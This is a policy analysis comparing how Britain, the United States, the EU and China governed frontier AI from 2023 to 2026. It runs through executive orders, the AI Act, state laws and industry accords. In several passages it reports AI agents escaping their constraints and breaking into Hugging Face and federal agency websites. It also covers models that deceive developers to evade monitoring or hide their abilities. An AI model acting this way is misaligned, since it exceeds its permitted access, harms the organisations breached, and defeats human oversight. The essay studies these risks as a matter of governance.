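On 12 October Narayan took a firmer line in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), promising to "legislate wherever necessary", although he began his account of the government's responsibilities with social harms such as intimate images made without a woman's consent. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore adding protection against loss of control to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. The bill mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, which would have to report serious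 attacks within 24 hours. Ministers also wanted a way to identify and report near misses involving AI.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. They identified ten gaps in British law and policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The government could not compel a company to hand over a model for testing, require it to report incidents, or stop a release. The committee recommended new powers and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It presented much of this as a way to win the trust AI needs to spread through the economy.

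Twelve days later Burnham told another committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He had asked the institute to publish its two directors' letter about their concerns, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors' view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also said they were highly uncertain.

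Burnham said humans must always keep control over AI systems and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He did not promise an AI bill, and Khan pointed out the next day that the government had refused only weeks earlier to commit to a bill or a dedicated regulator. Britain still has no law specific to frontier AI, and the proposed changes to the cyber security rules are the closest thing to a legal duty on loss of control.

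### Models, access or party?

The release of new models only partly explains the events of 2023. The government published its white paper four months after ChatGPT's release and two weeks after GPT-4's, yet still chose light-touch regulation. There was no comparable advance between then and June, when Sunak announced the summit. But a white paper takes months to draft, so ministers may have needed time to absorb the advances already made. Capability is a worse explanation for early 2025, when models were improving quickly but the promised bill stalled.

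By November 2026, AI agents had reportedly carried out attacks abroad, and a cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack on the ministry. Such an incident still has to be interpreted. Chatham House, a London think tank, treats framing as one of four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance, along with authority, existing channels for coordination, and the incentives of those involved. An attack on a ministry can be a reason to replace old software, and Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences. It is weaker evidence for the danger he stressed most that day, AI that nobody can control, because people using AI to break into computers are a different problem.

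Access to the prime minister mattered, at least for timing. Sunak met the three company heads two weeks before he announced his summit, and Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before his warning. But access does not determine which vision a prime minister adopts. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. Clifford later wrote Labour's growth plan.

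The institute also gave people worried about loss of control a lasting way to reach the prime minister. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who wrote to Burnham, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. This looks like an early form of lock-in, but not necessarily a harmful one, because an agency that has studied a danger for three years may be the first to notice it growing.

Changes of governing party explain Britain's policy shifts the least. The Conservatives were in power throughout 2023, and Labour was in power both before and after the shift of 2026, with Narayan as AI minister under both Starmer and Burnham. Labour took office before the turn of early 2025, but it had promised tighter rules for frontier companies and then moved the other way. The change of government in Washington that January may have mattered more, because Britain depends on American companies for frontier models and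 for voluntary access to test them. Kyle may have had an American audience in mind when he told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech, since the founding paper had not made that one of its test subjects.

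## The United States, 2023 to 2026

A change of governing party explains more about AI policy in the United States than in Britain. The biggest American shift came when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president in January 2025. Trump's decisions in 2026 are a better test of how a vision of AI affects policy by itself, because the president stayed the same. Within a few months, he had to respond to a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and then to AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers without being told to.

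### Biden's order of 2023

Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit began. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had eight guiding principles. Biden wanted AI to be safe and secure, but also to respect workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. He said he would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and that AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and health care.

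The order also covered frontier models, under the name "dual-use foundation models". Biden gave three examples of how such a model could threaten national security or public health. It could help people without expertise to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is a central fear of people who hold the existential-risk vision.

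Companies that built these models had to report to the Commerce Department. Biden took the power to require this from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for the sake of national defence. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, meaning single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of a large computing cluster also had to report it if it could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in

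$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

Real training runs take longer, because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum speed. Still, the rule gave the government a way to learn where in the country a company could train such a model within weeks.

The companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for faults and dangerous abilities. At first these results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself. No publicly known model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order, so he was acting more on a forecast than on observed abilities. The reporting rules required companies to tell the government what they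 found but did not let it stop a release.

That first list of test results did not include bias. Biden instead told federal agencies to enforce existing laws against discrimination, and his budget office issued rules for the agencies' own use of AI. This is mixed evidence for the diversion charge. The same document addressed both present and future harms, and neither displaced the other, but the new reporting duty on frontier companies mainly concerned future harms.

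### What Trump dropped, kept and renamed

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered that goal.

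The only fault in AI systems that Trump's order names is "ideological bias" or "engineered social agendas". In federal policy under Biden, "bias" had mostly meant that a system treats people unfairly, for example by rejecting qualified women, but under Trump it means that a model has a political slant. In July 2025 he signed a further order to keep such models out of federal agencies.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the federal AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical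 weapons". It would also look for backdoors in foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw its emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation". *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Both readings are partly right. Tests for hacking and weapons fitted the new mandate easily, but "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for loss of control, because people who fear it are mostly worried about what later models will do and about models that behave well during tests.

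The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July with the title "Winning the Race", opens with a statement from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the plan also addresses AI's dangers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists biosecurity, safeguards against deepfakes, model evaluations and interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does) among the plan's priorities. The plan also proposes research on ways to keep AI systems under control.

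The table shows how these documents treat five dangers from Biden's order and a sixth, political slant, which Trump added. NIST, the federal standards agency, houses CAISI and publishes a framework that companies use to manage AI risks.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump administration documents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI systems | A guiding principle, with instructions to agencies | No longer a priority; the Action Plan would delete diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework |
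| Misinformation | Among the harms of irresponsible use | The Action Plan would delete it from NIST's framework |
| Political slant in models | Absent | A reason for federal agencies not to use a model |
| Help with biological weapons | Companies had to report test results | Voluntary tests |
| Automated hacking | Companies had to report test results | Voluntary tests |
| Evasion of human control | Part of the definition of a dangerous model; reports on self-copying | Absent from CAISI's list of risks; a research topic in the Action Plan |

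Dangers that officials could present as threats to national security kept the firmest place in AI policy, though companies no longer had to report on them. Either the economic vision or party politics could explain this. Trump was removing diversity programmes across the federal government at the time, so the removal of discrimination as a concern in AI policy is weak evidence of how he pictured AI.

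### Two state laws and an order against them

Two states added duties for AI companies while the federal government was removing them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. The law uses Biden's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. It targets catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a frontier model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing this risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the plan.

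California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The third example in Biden's order described almost the same danger, but California adds a reporting deadline and a penalty.

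New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

Trump signed his order against state AI laws that same month, between the two governors' signatures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the order's purpose as protecting American AI from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. It singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump still needed judges or Congress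 to agree with him.

All three governments faced the same models, so the models' capabilities cannot explain why they worried about different things. Party affiliation might explain it, since both governors are Democrats. The economic vision had some influence in California too. A year before he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

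### Mythos and the postponed order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was strikingly good at finding flaws in widely used software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street companies. Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. The company was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, so officials had a political reason to dismiss its warning as publicity. Their alarm despite this is good evidence that the model's abilities mattered.

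The White House drafted an order under which companies could let the government examine such models before release, and invited executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Several technology figures spent the night before the ceremony lobbying against the draft, including Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted".

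Trump cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed an order on the same subject without a ceremony.

Accounts differ on how much the order changed before it was signed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the earlier version as stricter. Its source credits Sacks with securing a shorter review and keeping the scheme voluntary, and says he and another official pushed for a ban on compulsory licensing. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and Lennett found that the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. If Sacks did secure the voluntary scheme and the licensing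 ban, he probably did so before the ceremony was cancelled.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences between the draft and the final order. The government would get a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, instead of up to 90, and the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to consult. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. Describing the draft as the work of "doomers" helped to delay it, and probably to shorten the review, but did not stop the policy.

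### Why hacking could become a federal priority

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains firm instructions to the government but none to AI companies. Agencies had 30 days to prioritize defending their computer systems. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The attorney general had to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

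Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of frontier models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then offer the government early access and help to choose the trusted partners who would receive the model next. The order includes an explicit statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

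The order gave hacking most of the four signs of a legitimate safety problem. It named hacking, assigned officials to it and set up a way to gather evidence about it. It also created duties, but only for the agencies that had to defend themselves against it.

Trump could accept this without giving up his vision of AI as a source of national strength. Hacking threatens banks and power companies, and he could present it as something that criminals and foreign adversaries do to America. More AI was also part of the remedy, because the order promotes AI tools for defence against hacking, including in rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Rapid adoption then serves both growth and safety. A danger that required slowing AI development would be much harder to fit into his vision.

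The models' own behaviour received less attention. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) warns that models can find unknown flaws "autonomously" and carry out complex operations with little human input. A system with those skills might also use them to escape its developer's control. Biden's order had recognised this by listing the two dangers side by side, while Trump's order dealt only with hacking.

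AI's hacking capability explains the timing of the meeting with the banks and the June order well. Hacking had been in Biden's 2023 order and on CAISI's list in 2025, but neither had led to anything as urgent. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was right about the danger, but Trump's replacement was weaker because it only invited companies to report, which Biden had required them to do.

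The economic vision explains that difference well, and Trump gave that explanation himself. Commercial interest is another explanation, but it did not push every company the same way. Several AI companies had planned to send executives to the May ceremony, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order in June.

The critics did not divide neatly by vision either. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the scheme was really voluntary and called it a win for the "military-industrial complex". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought it was a step in the right direction, but feared that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. Thierer and Londoño worried mainly about state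 power, which is more a concern about government than a vision of AI's future.

### The speech at the United Nations

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of hacks carried out by AI systems. OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and in late September the company revealed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Some of the companies' researchers warned that they did not fully understand the technology, and Geoffrey Hinton told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

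These incidents do not appear to have changed federal policy on loss of control as Mythos changed it on hacking, which suggests that new evidence of a danger is not enough on its own. Trump had already dismissed warnings of catastrophe, and he did so again on 22 September in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that he said the people who now claimed AI would "kill us all" were the same ones who had predicted death from global warming. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to encourage it, "not rein it in", though he added that "we have to be careful". He also said that American documents would from now on call the technology "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake.

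Trump's speech at the UN combined the economic and techno-utopian visions. He expected something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins".

### The order on "super intelligence"

A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order that makes "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), federal letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents must use the new term or its abbreviation, SI. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order applies only as far as the law allows. Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence"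 and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The order mentions no other consultation.

Under the order, "super intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in existing American law. That definition, which Biden's order also used, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a spam filter. People who fear extinction from AI reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which nobody has built. An official who wants to warn about such AI now has to explain that they are not using the word in its federal sense.

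The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. A new definition could eventually matter more than the name, because other laws and orders use the statutory definition, and changing it could alter which systems they cover.

The renaming provides no funding and imposes no safety duty on anyone. It publicly expresses a vision of AI, but it also had a political purpose. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as part of an attempt to counter the backlash against AI and data centres. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had begun to call data centres "superintelligence factories". Some AI companies told Lawler privately that they would use the new term with the president and federal agencies, and others did not expect it to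 spread any further. Few Americans prefer it. So far, the president's authority has changed how people talk to him but has not brought the term into general use.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that a company should have:

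- The people who train and run frontier models monitor their abilities and their alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend. They also watch for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that the models do not break into systems themselves.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
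- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord recognises the models' own behaviour as a danger, which the June order did not, evidently because of the incidents. Musk and Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May draft, both signed. But the accord gives the government no access to models and no power to punish a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised "tremendous self-regulation" and said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*).

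Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both views are consistent with the text, which accepts that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

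In 2026, the president responded to Mythos by setting deadlines for federal agencies, but he responded to the escapes by accepting promises from companies. His vision of AI helps to explain the difference, because rules against escape would bind American developers, while better defences mostly bind the government. The dangers also differed in scale, since Mythos could have endangered the whole banking system and the escaped agents had done less damage than that. The midterm elections were five weeks away, opposition to data centres was worrying Republicans, and AI executives were among the large donors to a committee that supports the president. Any of these could have made a friendly meeting with the industry more attractive than a dispute with it.

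Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, the central demand of people who hold the existential-risk vision. The bill uses "superintelligence" in its older sense. Trump's order defines the word so broadly that a ban using that definition would cover spam filters.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft shows what the company wanted after the "start" that Amodei had signed. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would let the government block a dangerous model if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. None of the federal orders since 2023 had given the government that power.

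Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. They had reason to object to its imminence test. The test would work if terrorists were about to use a model in an attack and the government found out in time. It would work much less well for a model that might be hiding its abilities, because there may be no evidence of the danger until the model acts. A company could also release a model before a court ruled. But a government that could block any model on suspicion could use that power against a company it disliked, and Anthropic had just spent months in a legal fight with the government.

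The draft would not require outside evaluators to hold a licence, although it would rely heavily on their competence and independence. An evaluator paid by the companies it examines has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic also proposed that federal law override some state laws. A single national rule would be cheaper for the company to follow than several state laws, and it could protect people in states that have no such law. But broad wording could remove duties California and New York had already attached to frontier models and leave only a power the federal government could rarely use. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

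## The European Union and China

The European Union already has a law under which a public authority can take a dangerous model off the market, while the US Congress was still debating one in late 2026. China also has binding rules on AI, though the firmest concern what AI systems tell the public. Regulators in both places had settled ideas about danger long before officials began to talk about AI and human survival. The EU's ideas came from product safety and fundamental rights, and China's came from the Communist Party's habit of pairing development with security.

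### Danger defined by use

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, and the law still treats most systems this way. According to *AI Act*, the Commission's official guide, the law bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows "high-risk" uses if the companies responsible meet requirements on, for example, data quality and human oversight. These uses include robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. The law places no requirements on most other uses, apart from some duties to tell people they are dealing with AI.

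European safety law has covered products like surgical robots for decades. Recruitment software doesn't injure anyone, but it can reject qualified women for years before anybody notices. It counts as high-risk because the Act, unlike most older product law, protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. This gives some support to Oldenburg and Papyshev's view that critics of present harms informed the Act, though Europe already had laws against discrimination and on automated decisions. They also describe the Act as focused on present harms instead of speculative ones. That description fits the 2021 draft, on which Bakiner's respondents commented, better than the law that passed.

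### How "systemic risk" entered the law

Sorting AI systems by use did not suit general-purpose models, which have no single use. The European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, addressed this gap by adding a chapter on these models. The Council had included general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, so it must have started working on the subject before the release. The stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" came out of negotiations in the second half of 2023.

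The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. Since nobody can measure all this directly, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. At full speed, the large computing cluster described in that order would get there in

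$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}$$

A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

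The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already required very large online platforms to assess "systemic risks", for example to elections. The term therefore did not come from people who fear extinction, and lawmakers could model the new duties on the earlier law. The AI Act's preamble mentions older concerns such as discrimination and disinformation, but it also includes new ones, such as models that copy themselves and models that escape human control because they do not follow human intentions.

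A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what companies should do in detail. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

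They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but it is not one of the four in the final code. The rules for frontier models therefore give more weight to loss of control than to discrimination, although discrimination remains central to the rules for high-risk uses.

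The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for these risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These closely resemble the four layers of control in the White House accord of September 2026. In the EU, though, a company that neglects the underlying duties can be fined.

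### Von der Leyen and the extinction statement

In September 2023, while negotiators were still working on the Act, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, treats this as a success for a campaign to divert attention from current harms. Tobacco companies used to delay regulation by asking for more research into a harm people had already suffered. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future harms, which makes current harms look small and the executives' expertise look indispensable. He notes that Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, and that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds after her warning.

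The vocabulary did change, but the law's history fits Kayser-Bril's account less well. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the underlying models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly because they wanted European AI companies to catch up. The deal reached that December still put binding duties on those developers and kept the rules on high-risk uses. If the executives hoped that talk of extinction would spare them regulation, they did not succeed in the EU. Kayser-Bril also says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission proposed postponing large parts of it more than two years after the speech, with the stated purpose of helping European companies compete.

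It is harder to tell whether her speech helped bring about the systemic-risk rules. The speech came before the rules, but so did GPT-4's release that March and Parliament's June proposal of duties for such models. Minutes or interviews showing that a negotiator cited the statement would be better evidence.

### The turn to competitiveness

In 2024 two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, published reports on the EU's economic weaknesses. That November, European leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission responded from February 2025 with ten packages of changes to existing laws, covering farming, chemicals and defence as well as AI, according to the Council's announcement of the AI changes. The Commission also dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

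The European Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026), and it was in force by the end of July. The postponements are therefore law, and the Commission could not shorten them on its own.

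| Obligation | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
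| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | In force; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, policing and border control | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in machinery | August 2027 | Left to machinery safety law |

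The longest delays affect the duties that deal most directly with biased decisions. An employer who rejects a woman because of faulty recruitment software can still break discrimination law, but the AI Act's requirements for that software do not apply yet. Even after they take effect, a system on the market before December 2027 will generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Software bought by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

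The duties concerning loss of control and weapons, by contrast, kept their dates. This outcome fits the diversion charge, but the official reasons for the delay did not concern future catastrophe. Companies needed technical standards to know what counted as, for example, adequate human oversight. The Commission requested these in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one. Developers of general-purpose models already had the code of practice to follow.

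The economic vision probably mattered too. A government worried about European competitiveness has much more reason to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, which affect banks, hospitals and manufacturers all over Europe, than the systemic-risk rules, which affect a small number of companies, most of them American. But leaders were also simplifying chemical and farming rules at the time, so they could have postponed the high-risk rules without any particular vision of AI.

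EU lawmakers still acted on some present harms. The ban on "nudifier" apps followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and became law within months. The scandal, which had identifiable victims, seems to have moved lawmakers faster than years of general criticism of AI. The Omnibus also makes it easier for companies to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, though it does not require them to look for it.

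Some lawyers think the changes were too small. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" because she considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus mostly delays them. As her criticism implies, EU law still includes a duty concerning discrimination. Whether that duty takes effect in 2027 will be a good indication of how much priority the EU still gives the issue.

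### From rules to enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

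OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *EU AI Regulation Enters the Phase of "Substantive Enforcement"*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, a threat it had not previously made in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

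After the agents escaped, Trump accepted promises from the companies, while the European Commission could demand evidence under a law written before the incidents. So far the Commission has mostly asked questions, and recalling a widely used American model would be a much harder decision. National enforcement is further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising AI.

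### Development and security in China

The Chinese government has long treated science as a means of developing the country and strengthening the state. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces this tradition in the government's approach to AI. The Party's usual formula is to coordinate development and security. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so one official phrase can refer to an unreliable product, a hostile foreign power or public unrest. In the same tradition, the 2017 AI plan presented AI as a means of keeping society stable.

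In China, the firmest duties on AI companies concern content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out material that incites subversion or undermines national unity and social stability. The rules also require them to prevent discrimination. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. A 2024 technical document made the testing more precise by specifying that a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought not to answer. Politically dangerous speech therefore meets all four tests of a legitimate safety problem, and regulators can punish a company that ignores it.

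China has had serious discussion of catastrophic risk from AI for some time, although Western commentators sometimes claim otherwise. Their claim may have seemed plausible in 2023, when none of the visions found in Richter's ten Chinese interviews was about extinction. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the danger entered official documents. In September 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, guided the release of an AI safety framework, which said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website connected that principle to threats to human survival.

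The first of these documents came almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't explain it. Chinese officials had taken part in the Bletchley Park summit, and the subject also had supporters in China. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the 2023 extinction statement. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with him, *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Loss of control may also be an easier idea for the Chinese state to accept than for the American one, because the Party could not control a system that no human can control.

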